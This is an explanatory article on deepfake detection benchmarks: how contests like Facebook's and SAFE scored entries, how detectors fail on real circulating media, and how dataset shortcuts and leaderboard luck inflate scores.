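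The ranking changed a great deal between the public and private tests. The five prize winners had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard. Meta AI reports that the best public score was 82.56%, and that the winner, Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18% on the private test.

### Log loss

Facebook ranked the entries by log loss, which penalises a detector for being confidently wrong. For each video the detector gives a probability $p$ that the video is fake. The penalty is $-\ln p$ if the video is fake and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is real, and the score is the average penalty over all $N$ videos:

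$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real video. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets 0.693. A correct answer given with 99% confidence costs only 0.01, but a wrong one costs 4.6, as much as 460 such correct answers. Entrants therefore gain by admitting doubt. About 40% of the final scores were worse than 0.69, so their owners would have done about as well or better by answering 0.5 every time.

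Seferbekov's log loss was 0.428, but sources disagree about what the 65.18% figure measures. Meta AI calls it accuracy, and Fortune (2020) accordingly reported that the best algorithm could tell real from fake just 65% of the time. On the dataset's own page, Facebook gives the same number as average precision, the share of flagged videos that are really fake, averaged over different thresholds. Biometric Update, a trade publication, said at the time that it wasn't clear how to interpret some of the contest's main results. The paper by Dolhansky and colleagues doesn't include the percentage.

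It is probably neither accuracy nor average precision. The winner's exact log loss was 0.42798, and

$$e^{-0.42798} = 0.6518.$$

The match to four digits suggests that someone converted the log loss back into a probability. If so, 65.18% is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the detector gave to the correct answer.

The log loss doesn't tell us how often the detector was right. A detector that always gave the correct answer a probability of 65.18% would have the same log loss and would never be wrong at a threshold of 0.5. So would a detector that always claimed 99% confidence and was right 91% of the time, except that it would be wrong in the other 9% of cases. There is therefore little support for the widely repeated claim that the best detector was right 65% of the time, or for the figure of 82% accuracy on the public test.

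The drop in performance from the public to the private test was still real. Dolhansky and colleagues show where it came from by reporting the log loss separately for the actors' clips and the internet videos.

| Team | Public rank | Whole private test | Actors' clips | Internet videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 37 | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
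| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.437 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

If the conversion is right, the best public score of 82.56% corresponds to a log loss of 0.192. The winners had about the same loss on clips of unseen actors, even with the new filters. Almost all of their loss came from the internet videos, on which Seferbekov barely beat a constant answer of 0.5 and NTechLab did slightly worse than that. Seferbekov won because his model had the lowest loss on the internet videos, although three of the other four were better on the actors' clips. The five total losses are within 0.01 of each other, so the exact order of the winners means little.

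On internet videos, the detectors tended to score fakes above real videos, with a best AUC of 0.734, but they were far too confident. Dolhansky and colleagues conclude that training on the actors' clips generalizes to real deepfakes. The AUC supports a modest version of this conclusion, since 0.734 is well above chance but far too low for automatic removal.

They also admit that log loss is the wrong measure for finding rare fakes in a large stream of videos. For that purpose they propose a weighted precision,

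$$\frac{TP}{TP + \alpha\,FP},$$

where $TP$ is the number of fakes caught, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, and $\alpha$ is how many times more common real videos are, relative to fakes, on the platform than in the test. Suppose a detector catches 4,500 of 5,000 fakes and wrongly flags 250 of 5,000 real videos. Its ordinary precision is 95%, but with $\alpha = 100$ the weighted precision is only 15%. Facebook didn't rank entries this way because the values can be tiny and noisy.

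### The SAFE challenge

The SAFE Synthetic Video Detection Challenge of 2025 shows how much benchmark design has changed. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball et al.) describes a contest covering generated video of any subject, including wildlife, sport, traffic and faces. Twelve teams made more than 600 submissions over 90 days. The organisers released no data, so the teams had to find their own training material and did not know what kinds of video the test contained.

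The real videos came from 21 sources, including drones, lectures, dashboard cameras, talk shows and footage from before the digital age. Some had captions or combined several shots, as many real videos online do. The organisers removed the sound and cut the clips to between five and ten seconds, the usual length of the generated ones.

The fakes came from 13 generators. For ten of them, the organisers matched the content. They picked 100 of the real videos at random and had a vision-language model, an AI system that handles both pictures and text, choose a clear frame from each and describe the scene. They then gave all ten generators the same frames and descriptions. This meant that a detector could not do well by learning that fakes tend to show certain subjects, and that differences in subject could not explain differences between the generators' scores.

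The other three generators produced talking people, driving scenes and indoor workspaces, without this matching. The real and generated files also differed technically. For instance, the real dashboard videos ran at 10 frames per second, while every generator's clips ran at 16 or more.

During the contest, a public leaderboard showed each team's scores for each source and generator, identified only by anonymous names. It covered six of the 13 generators and about half of the real sources. The final ranking used the full set, including the videos behind the public scores, so it did not test models only on new material. Teams could submit a model, with all the code needed to run it, up to three times a day. The organisers' system installed each model, cut off its internet access, and ran it on the hidden videos with the same hardware and time limit for every team.

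Each detector had to output a score and a label of real or generated, so the teams chose their own thresholds. The organisers ranked the detectors by balanced accuracy. In the first task, the generated videos came straight from the generator. In the second, the organisers put a smaller selection of real and generated videos through 14 kinds of post-processing, including compression, resizing, blur, captions and speed changes.

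| Team | First task: balanced accuracy | First task: AUC | Second task: balanced accuracy | Second task: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP-UNINA (Naples) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| ISPL-Realynx (Milan) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| DASH (Sungkyunkwan University) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The results on the first task are impressive for teams that had seen none of the data. The Naples team won after training on four older generators, none of which was in the test. DASH used only one generator and 2,000 YouTube videos. Several of the best teams also made their own matched pairs by passing real footage through an autoencoder. The rebuilt clip shows the same scene but carries traces of the autoencoder, so the detector can learn only from those traces.

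Trapeznikov and colleagues conclude that a detector's design and training method matter as much as training on a wide range of generators, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. On two of the generators missing from the public leaderboard, DASH had an AUC of 0.62, while the Milan team, which had trained on more than 45 generators, reached about 0.95. The average AUC of the top five teams was 0.94 for the generators on the public leaderboard and 0.84 for the others. The three unmatched generators explain only part of this gap, because the average for the other four is still about 0.86. Some of those four may simply be harder to detect, since the organisers didn't choose the withheld generators at random.

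Post-processing the videos worsened every team's results, but in different ways. In the second task, the Naples detector caught 66% of the fakes, down from 84%, and still correctly labelled 82% of the real videos. The Milan detector still caught 82% of the fakes but correctly labelled only 59% of the real videos. Ordinary H.264 compression, which most online video goes through, lowered the top teams' average AUC from 0.88 to 0.77. Filming a screen with another camera lowered it to 0.62. The organisers had expected this to disguise the fakes, but at the teams' chosen thresholds it also led detectors to label real videos as generated.

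No detector worked well with a false alarm rate below 1%, even on untouched videos. Fakes are rare on a large platform, so false alarms would still far outnumber the fakes caught.

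## Do high-scoring detectors catch the fakes that circulate?

Detectors with nearly perfect scores on laboratory benchmarks miss many of the fakes that people see online, and some do no better than guessing. Several research teams have shown this by running existing detectors on media that had spread on social networks. The causes are harder to establish than the failure, but some are much easier to fix than others.

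### Media that people reported in 2024

TrueMedia.org was a non-profit service that checked suspicious media, at first for journalists and fact-checkers and later for anyone. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from the media TrueMedia.org's users submitted and from posts that users of the social network X had flagged as possibly manipulated. It has 2,036 videos (964 of them fake), 1,820 audio recordings and 1,975 images. The material comes from 88 websites and includes 52 languages, though about 79% of it is in English. Earlier collections of deepfakes found online relied on searches for clips labelled as deepfakes, so they missed the ones meant to deceive.

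A team of seven labelled the items by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs such as lips that didn't match the sound. They dropped items that they couldn't label or that had no realistic human face. People mostly submitted items they couldn't judge, so both the fakes and the real items are probably harder to classify than average.

Chandra and colleagues ran three freely available detectors for each medium without retraining them, and compared the results with each detector's scores on the test data its makers had used.

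| Medium | Detector | AUC on makers' test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 34% |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 46% |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 57% |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 46% |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 42% |
| Images | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 40% |
| Images | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 47% |
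| Images | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 46% |

The paper's best-known result is that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These are relative falls, averaged over the three detectors for each medium:

$$\text{relative fall} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{old}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{new}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{old}}}.$$

GenConViT's score drops from 0.96 to 0.63, a relative drop of 34%. The average relative drops for audio and images match the published figures, but the average for video is 41%, not the published 50%.

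Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector whose AUC falls by half, from 1 to 0.5, does no better than guessing. GenConViT lost 72% of its advantage over guessing, and the other two video detectors lost practically all of theirs.

The comparison is somewhat harsh, though. GenConViT's old score, for example, is an average that includes FaceForensics++ and Facebook's contest data, and detectors tend to do best on the kind of data their makers designed them for. Some of the drop in scores would probably appear on any unfamiliar benchmark. The audio detectors also had to judge four-second pieces of longer recordings. Some pieces were silent, and even retrained detectors did much worse on those.

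Commercial detectors did better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 models from seven companies and agreed not to say which model was which. The best video model was right 78% of the time, with an AUC of 0.79, but the third best was right only 59% of the time. The best audio model reached 89%. That figure may overstate its accuracy, because when the team couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake.

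No commercial model reached 90%, the accuracy that Chandra and colleagues expect of a trained analyst. They inferred this figure from a check in which the team's leader reviewed a tenth of the items and disagreed with fewer than 10% of the labels in each medium. Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy, since two analysts can make the same mistake. The analysts could also search the web, while a detector has only the file. Ordinary viewers didn't judge the clips, so the results don't show whether a detector does better than someone scrolling through a feed.

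### Political fakes

The Political Deepfakes Incident Database collects political fakes that spread on social media, mostly in the United States, along with real items that people wrongly called fake. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors from universities, government and industry on 232 images and 173 videos from the database. They also asked general AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, for the probability that each item was AI-generated. They used every tool as released, since an ordinary user couldn't retrain it.

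| Type of tool | AUC on images, lowest to highest | AUC on videos, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Academic detectors | 0.49–0.75 | 0.55–0.74 |
| Government-funded detectors | 0.30–0.57 | 0.51–0.66 |
| Commercial detectors | 0.39–0.96 | 0.45–0.78 |
| General AI models, paid | 0.65–0.97 | 0.72–0.85 |
| General AI models, free | 0.54–0.74 | 0.27–0.52 |

The three government-funded detectors came from a DARPA programme that has since ended. One was trained on images from a single older generator, so its poor results on recent fakes are unsurprising. The best commercial tools did well on images, but only three commercial tools accepted video, and all three did worse on video than on images.

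Always answering "fake" would be right for 82% of the videos, and none of the three commercial tools matched that. The published rates imply 141 fake and 32 real videos, although the paper's text gives slightly different totals. On those numbers, one of the tools, AI or Not, caught 117 of the fakes but also flagged 19 of the real videos. Another, Hive Moderation, flagged only three real videos but caught only 48 fakes. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.62.

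GPT-5 had the highest AUC for both images and videos. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models may benefit from searching online. Many of the items were well-known incidents that fact-checkers had already written about, so a model might recognise the story without finding any flaw in the image or video. This would not work on a fake too new for fact-checkers to have covered.

The labels also make the tools look worse than they are. Lin and colleagues counted memes, Photoshop edits and other simple manipulations as fake, even when they were made without AI. A deepfake detector that doesn't flag a crudely edited photograph is working as intended, but it gets marked wrong. The test is therefore a better measure of whether these tools protect people from misleading political media than of whether they detect deepfakes.

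*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar order among 36 detectors tested on 100 images chosen for difficulty. Commercial services typically did best, followed by general AI models and then free detectors. Some detectors ranked the images well but classified them poorly at the threshold their makers had set, a problem most buyers would have no way to notice.

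### Newer generators, overlays and unfamiliar subjects

Chandra and colleagues checked the detectors' mistakes by hand to see which kinds of media caused them. Two of the video detectors were on average 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from newer generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which make the whole picture. After retraining on part of the benchmark, the gap shrank to about 5%. New generators therefore explain part of the failure, and training on examples of their output greatly reduces that part.

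Detectors tend to classify fakes from unfamiliar generators as real. *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (Ahmad, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a detector with a balanced accuracy of 99.7% on one benchmark. On three other datasets, it still recognised real videos reliably, but not fakes from generators it hadn't seen. One would expect this result if the detector had learned the traces of particular generators and classified videos without those traces as real.

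Detection also depends on what happens to a video after someone makes it. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepFake-MIX, a dataset of more than 50,000 clips that combines 26 forgery methods with videos from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. The accuracy of LAA-Net, a detector from 2024, fell from 99% on an earlier benchmark to 69% on the clips from social media. The people, forgery methods and editing all differed between the two sets, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall.

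To isolate one of them, Yang and colleagues added overlays to laboratory videos, of the kind that users and platforms often use. The table gives the average accuracy of four detectors, trained on each of three datasets in turn.

| Training data | No overlay | Watermark | Subtitles | Scrolling comments | Stickers and emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 78% | 58% | 60% | 45% | 57% |
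| Celeb-DF | 89% | 59% | 48% | 54% | 57% |
| DeeperForensics-1.0 | 99% | 66% | 73% | 81% | 67% |

The forgeries are no newer or better than before, so the overlays must be responsible for the lower scores. The most damaging overlay differs between training sets, so a detector's performance on subtitled video is a poor guide to how it will handle a watermark. Among beauty filters, heavy skin smoothing raised the share of real faces that one detector flagged as fake from 27% to 39%, and heavy brightening raised the share of fakes that it labeled real from 22% to 35%.

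The effect of compression is harder to isolate in media that have already circulated. Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred, recoloured and rotated their political images and video frames, and most detectors' AUCs changed by less than 10%. But social networks had already compressed these files at least once, which may already have caused much of the loss in detection performance. In the SAFE contest, which started from clean files, ordinary compression clearly lowered the scores.

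Unfamiliar subjects are a third cause. Most video detectors are built on the assumption that any forgery is in the face and lasts for the whole clip. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, their accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces, and 17% lower when the forger had changed something else, such as an object or the location. After retraining, the first gap shrank to 17% but the second grew to 35%. More training data may not help much if the detector analyzes only faces.

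Language seems to matter less than background music. The retrained audio detectors were 7% less accurate on languages other than English and 18% less accurate when there was music in the background. But there was so little material in most of the 52 languages that the average could hide much worse results for some of them. Chandra and colleagues could not see or hear a cause for many of the remaining mistakes, so these three explanations don't account for the whole loss in accuracy.

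### Training on recent fakes

Better training data can recover much of the lost performance. Chandra and colleagues retrained the free detectors on 60% of their benchmark and tested them on the rest. GenConViT's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82, recovering more than half of its loss and slightly exceeding the best commercial video model. FTCN's rose from 0.50 to 0.71, while Styleflow's barely improved. All three audio detectors reached about 0.9. The companies' advantage may therefore lie mainly in their data, as Chandra and colleagues suggest. Yang and colleagues report a smaller gain for detectors trained on DeepFake-MIX, about 10% in accuracy on unfamiliar data.

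The first of these experiments used training and test items from the same year and the same sources. It therefore shows that a detector trained on fakes from 2024 can detect others from that year, but not that it would detect fakes from 2025.

There is some evidence that age alone isn't the problem. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, trained a detector only on FaceForensics++, from 2019, and tested it on 14 other datasets. They started from a large general image network and adjusted just 0.03% of its internal numbers, so that it would keep most of what it already knew. One version had these AUCs:

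| Test dataset | Year | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's contest data | 2019 | 0.86 |
| Celeb-DF, second version | 2020 | 0.95 |
| DFDM | 2022 | 1.00 |
| IDForge | 2024 | 0.98 |
| DeepSpeak, second version | 2025 | 0.78 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 2025 | 0.86 |

Facebook's data from 2019 was harder than three of the later sets in the table, so difficulty has not risen steadily with time. A detector trained only on DeepSpeak's 2025 data did poorly on several older sets, while one trained on the four methods of FaceForensics++ often did well on newer ones. Variety in the training data seems to matter at least as much as recency.

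This result shows that a new generator doesn't always make older detectors worthless, but it doesn't contradict the field tests, because all 14 sets are academic and the detector looks only at the largest face in each frame. The second version of DeepSpeak was also the hardest set for all five detectors that Yermakov and colleagues compared, so the newest fakes may be starting to get harder to detect.

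The most recent results on video generators come from BitMind, a company that sells a detector. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes the company's system, which pays outside participants to make fakes that fool its detectors and to build detectors that catch them. Miyachi and Uys compared three versions on the same set of videos, which included output from Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6 and Wan 2.6. The November 2025 version, which had not been trained on output from the generators in the test, had an AUC of 0.864. The January version reached 0.904 and the April version 0.936.

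The later versions had trained on other videos from these generators, so the gain shows how quickly training can improve a detector, not how well the detector handles generators it hasn't trained on. The first score is still far above chance, which suggests that a current detector performs somewhat worse on new generators but doesn't fail completely. The April version also flagged 80% of about 17,000 generated videos that participants made more than two months after its release. That collection contained no real videos, so the result doesn't measure false alarms.

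False alarms matter a great deal on circulating video. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, the April version had an AUC of 0.822, slightly above the best commercial result from 2024. But when Miyachi and Uys set its threshold to flag only 1% of real videos, it caught just 24% of the fakes.

### A million videos with 100 fakes

Suppose that a platform receives a million videos and that 100 of them are fake. A detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos, for a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, higher than that of any team in the SAFE contest. It catches 90 fakes. It also flags 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995 real videos. The chance that a flagged video is fake is then

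$$\frac{90}{90 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.0018,$$

or about one in 556. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could flag no more than 90 real videos, which is about one in 11,000. A stricter threshold helps less than it may seem. If BitMind's detector performed as it did on Deepfake-Eval-2024, with 1% false alarms, it would catch about 24 of the 100 fakes and raise 9,999 false alarms.

A platform therefore can't remove videos based on a detector's score alone. Checking all the alarms in the first example by hand would take more than 4,000 hours at five minutes each. The scores are more useful for videos that are spreading quickly or that users have reported, because fakes are probably more common among them and missing one does more harm.

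A newsroom is in a better position, since it checks only clips that somebody already doubts. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, which consists largely of clips that people had asked to have checked, 47% of the videos were fake. Out of 100 such clips, the best commercial model would catch 36 of the 47 fakes and wrongly flag 11 real ones. About three out of four flagged clips would be fake. A flag is a good reason for a journalist to look harder for the original source, but it is too weak to justify calling a politician's video fake in print.

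A false alarm does much less harm at a bank that checks customers by video. Suppose 10,000 people apply for accounts and ten of them use deepfakes. The detector from the first example stops nine of the ten and sends about 500 honest customers to a second check, which may be acceptable if that check is quick. A fraudster who tries again is a greater danger. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 65%. A bank would have to limit repeated attempts as well as buy a good detector.

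### Documented harms

Deshmukh and colleagues review documented harms, including fraud through impersonation in live video calls (one case cost a multinational firm tens of millions of dollars), sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, and political disinformation. The field tests are closest to political disinformation. Journalists and fact-checkers were the main early users of TrueMedia.org, and Lin and colleagues chose only political material. The older benchmarks consist mostly of videos of celebrities and paid actors, and ordinary YouTube clips.

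Benchmark organisers have good reason to leave out sexual images, because distributing them to researchers would repeat the harm to the people they show. A high score on celebrity interviews therefore gives little evidence of how well a detector would catch fake sexual images. Detection is also only a small part of the remedy, because the victim already knows the image is fake, and a platform can remove a sexual image because the person in it did not consent, whether or not AI was used to make it.

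Benchmark detectors examine finished files, with as much computing time as the organisers allow, but someone on a video call with an impersonator needs a warning before sending the money. That person can also ask the caller to do something that the forgery software handles badly, such as passing a hand across the face. Chandra and colleagues list a dataset from 2022, GOTCHA, for this kind of challenge and response. None of the field tests measures this method.

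The benchmarks cover some of the fakes used in investment fraud. A typical advert shows a celebrity recommending a scheme, and the forger may alter the lips, clone the voice, or both. Celeb-DF++ includes talking faces of celebrities, but Lin and colleagues left out real footage with fake sound, which is one of the cheapest ways to make such an advert. Adverts also tend to have captions and background music, both of which lowered detectors' scores in the field tests. Chandra and colleagues sort detectors' mistakes by features such as music or mixed faces, not by the fake's purpose, so their results can't show what share of fraudulent adverts a detector would stop.

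## How can a score rise without better detection?

A detector's score can go up because it has learned a shortcut, such as a difference in format between the real and fake files. It can also go up because people submitted many entries, or tested on many datasets, and reported the best result. Neither gain helps the detector catch fakes outside the test.

### Silence at the start of fake clips

FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M are two of the most widely used datasets of fake video with sound. FakeAVCeleb has 500 real clips and about 19,500 fakes. AV-Deepfake1M has more than a million clips, and its fakes change only a few words of what a person says. In *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) found that the fakes in both datasets begin with a very brief silence. Classifying clips by the length of this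 silence alone gives an AUC above 0.98. When they trimmed it off, one detector's AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.549, so nearly all of its success had come from the silence, which a forger could remove with any editing program.

*DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports that the silence in FakeAVCeleb occurs in every type of fake that has a cloned voice. A single program, SV2TTS, made all of those voices, so the silence probably came from the program itself or from the step that joined its output to the video.

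Speech researchers had already found this problem. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* reports that models using only the length of the opening silence had an equal error rate of 15.1% on data from the ASVspoof 2019 contest, a benchmark for detecting fake speech. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged, and guessing gives 50%.

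Testing on a second dataset, the usual way to catch a shortcut, fails if both datasets share the shortcut. In *Investigating self-supervised representations for audio-visual deepfake detection*, Boldisor, Smeu and colleagues (2025) left a speech network's internal numbers at their random starting values and trained only a linear classifier on its output. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can learn only simple rules.

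| Classifier trained on | AUC on FakeAVCeleb | AUC on AV-Deepfake1M |
|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | 0.998 | 0.920 |
| AV-Deepfake1M | 0.978 | 0.988 |

This network had never learned anything about speech, so the silence is a much more likely explanation for the 0.978 than any ability to recognise a cloned voice. Most papers would still present the score as excellent generalization.

One remedy is to train only on real videos, so that the model can't learn to link the silence to fakes. It might, for example, learn how lips and sound normally match and flag clips where they don't. But Boldisor and colleagues found that models trained this way detected deepfakes less well than models trained on both real and fake videos.

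### Differences in file format and size

GenImage is a large collection of real and generated pictures that researchers use to test image detectors. Its real photographs are JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, and its fakes are PNG files, which keep all of it. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists five other datasets with much the same difference.

They first compressed the fakes and found that detectors trained on GenImage then classified many of them as real. Compression might also have destroyed traces of the generator, so they next compressed uncompressed real photographs, which contain no such traces. One detector correctly labelled 80.5% of these photographs as real before compression, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression, so its labels depended partly on JPEG compression.

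Picture size was a second shortcut. Each generator in GenImage makes square pictures of one fixed size, while the photographs vary in size and shape. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs that were about as large as the fakes they had trained on.

Grommelt and colleagues then trained detectors on real and fake pictures with matching compression and similar sizes, and tested them on pictures from all eight generators. Average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. Removing the size shortcut could raise the average because the shortcut only works when the test fakes are the same size as the training fakes. Scores fell where the sizes did match. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, which makes pictures of the same size, so some of their earlier success on this "unseen" generator had come from the shortcut.

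The remedy, matching, cut the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a compression-matched version of GenImage with only 5,000 real and 5,000 fake pictures.

Video datasets have a similar problem. Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026), in *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, tried to separate real from fake videos without opening them. They divided each file's size by the length of the video and treated a larger result as a sign of a fake. This gave an AUC of 0.91 on data from the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge, a contest with over a million videos, and 0.86 on FakeAVCeleb. File size alone gave 0.70 and 0.66 on these two datasets, but 0.50 on Facebook's contest data, the same as guessing.

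A detector that receives only the decoded pictures and sound can't read the file size. But if the fakes went through an extra round of compression, for example, that could also leave marks in the picture. Astrid and Foteinopoulou haven't established why the file sizes differ, and they don't claim that any detector has used this shortcut. Checking for such a difference takes minutes, so there is little excuse for publishing a dataset without doing it.

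### Real and fake versions of the same video

Unmatched content, such as different rooms in the real and fake clips, can also give a detector a shortcut. Yermakov and colleagues tested whether pairing each fake with its source video prevents this. They used FaceForensics++ to build 20 training sets in which each fake shared its background with a real video in the set, and 20 in which none did. All 40 sets had the same real videos and the same number of fakes.

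Detectors trained on the unpaired sets fitted their training data faster but did worse on validation videos from other datasets, and their performance on those videos began to decline sooner. This is probably because the two videos in a pair differ only in the changes made by the forgery program.

Pairing is easy for face swaps but harder for fully generated scenes, and it controls only the content. The fakes in FakeAVCeleb also come from real source videos, yet that dataset still has both the silence and the difference in file size. An organiser has to match the processing as well, for instance by cutting, joining and saving the real videos in the same way as the fakes.

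### The frozen-model audit

People found shortcuts like these by testing particular features they suspected. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (Pagon, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general check, measuring how well a model that wasn't designed to detect fakes does on a benchmark.

Their video test used AIGVDBench, a benchmark with more than 440,000 videos and 31 generators. They started with V-JEPA 2, a model that had learned from unlabelled video, and froze it, meaning that its internal numbers stayed fixed throughout. They fed eight frames of each clip into it. Such a model processes a clip in many successive layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every small region of the clip. Pagon and colleagues averaged these lists over all the regions, which left one list $z$ per clip for each layer. They then fitted a linear classifier to each layer, with the score

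$$s = w \cdot z + b,$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the only things that training can change. The training data contained real videos and fakes from a single generator, Open-Sora. Finally, they scored the fakes from each generator against a shared set of real videos and averaged the AUCs.

For Celeb-DF++ they did the same with DINOv3, a general image model, and trained the classifier on the older Celeb-DF data.

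| Benchmark | Frozen model with linear classifier | Best specialist detector | Specialists it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGVDBench | 0.8851 | 0.8982 | 8 of the top 10 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 0.7972 | 0.830 | 7 of 8 |

Pagon and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly reward general understanding of video or images rather than skill at forensics. They argue that if a model with no knowledge of forgery can nearly match specialist detectors, a high score doesn't show that those detectors have learned much about forgery. They also doubt that fakes this easy to distinguish from real material resemble the work of forgers who keep improving their methods.

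The comparison somewhat favors the frozen model because Pagon and colleagues report the layer that did best on the test data. Someone building a detector would have to choose a layer beforehand, and on Celeb-DF++ the AUC was 0.797 at the sixth layer but 0.483, worse than guessing, at the eleventh. The best specialist on both benchmarks, Effort, is also a general image model with light adjustments, so its narrow lead is little evidence of how a detector built from scratch would compare.

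Yermakov and colleagues found a much larger gap. They froze three general image models, including a version of DINOv3, and trained linear classifiers on FaceForensics++. The average AUCs across 14 other datasets were between 0.71 and 0.76. Tuning 0.03% of each model's parameters and modifying the training objective raised all three averages to about 0.91. Part of the gap may come from using only the final layer, which was not the best one in the audit. Even so, a frozen model does not solve most face-swap benchmarks.

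A frozen model that has learned how ordinary video looks and moves may well register where a generated video looks or moves differently. Those differences are real traces of generation, so a detector that uses them is detecting generated video, whatever the model was first trained for. Boldisor and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained linear classifiers on general features, using labels only for whole videos, and then checked which moments in each clip raised the score. For many of the features, these were mainly the altered moments and not the opening silence.

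The audit can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a linear classifier will use a shortcut as readily as a real trace. Pagon and colleagues also ran their method on the ASVspoof 2019 speech data, where it had an equal error rate of 4.78%, close to the 4.04% of the best single system in the contest. Silence in that dataset can reveal which clips are fake, so these figures don't show what the classifier learned. Finding out would require changing only the suspected feature, as Grommelt and colleagues did with compression and Smeu and colleagues did with silence.

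When a specialized detector and a frozen model score nearly the same on a benchmark, that is good evidence that the detector's elaborate design adds little there, but much weaker evidence that the benchmark itself is faulty.

Pagon and colleagues also measured how far each generator's fakes lay from the real and fake training videos, using the numbers that the frozen model produced. Generators whose fakes lay closer to the training fakes were easier to detect, with a rank correlation of up to 0.94. The AUC was almost 1 for some generators but only 0.63 for Wan and 0.66 for Pika. Some of the 31 generators therefore add little to the test, because their output resembles the fakes used to train the detector. The correlation is partly built in, since the distances and the classifier both depend on the same numbers.

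Pagon and colleagues recommend that organisers run a frozen model with a linear classifier while building a benchmark. Running this test took them one high-end graphics processor and at least a terabyte of storage, which most research groups can afford.

### The best of a thousand entries

A leaderboard's top score is usually too high even if every model on it is free of shortcuts. Suppose a detector would be right 80% of the time on an endless supply of videos, and the test has 4,000. Its measured accuracy will vary by chance, with a standard error of

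$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{4000}} \approx 0.0063,$$

or 0.63 percentage points. Now suppose 1,000 people independently submit detectors that are all exactly this good. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the leader will score about 82%. Its apparent lead of 2 points is pure luck and will vanish on the next set of videos.

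Facebook's contest had around 35,000 entries. If they had all been equally good and independent, luck alone would have made the top scorer look about 2.6 points better than it was. Actual entries share designs and therefore mistakes, so the real effect is smaller. Luck of this size could easily reorder a crowded leaderboard, but it can't account for the winners' much worse results on the internet videos in the private test.

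Entrants who learn from each posted score can raise their scores far more than luck would. Suppose a contest hands out 4,000 test videos without labels, half of them fake, and posts the accuracy of every set of answers. An entrant with no detector submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Some will score slightly above 50% and some slightly below. The entrant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 sets for each video. The vote will be right on about 65% of these videos, but the entrant will still be guessing on any others and get about 50% right.

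Submission limits make it impractical to raise a score through repeated entries. The FaceForensics++ leaderboard allows one entry every two weeks, so 1,000 entries would take 38 years. The limit also slows honest entrants, who have to wait two weeks to learn whether an idea worked.

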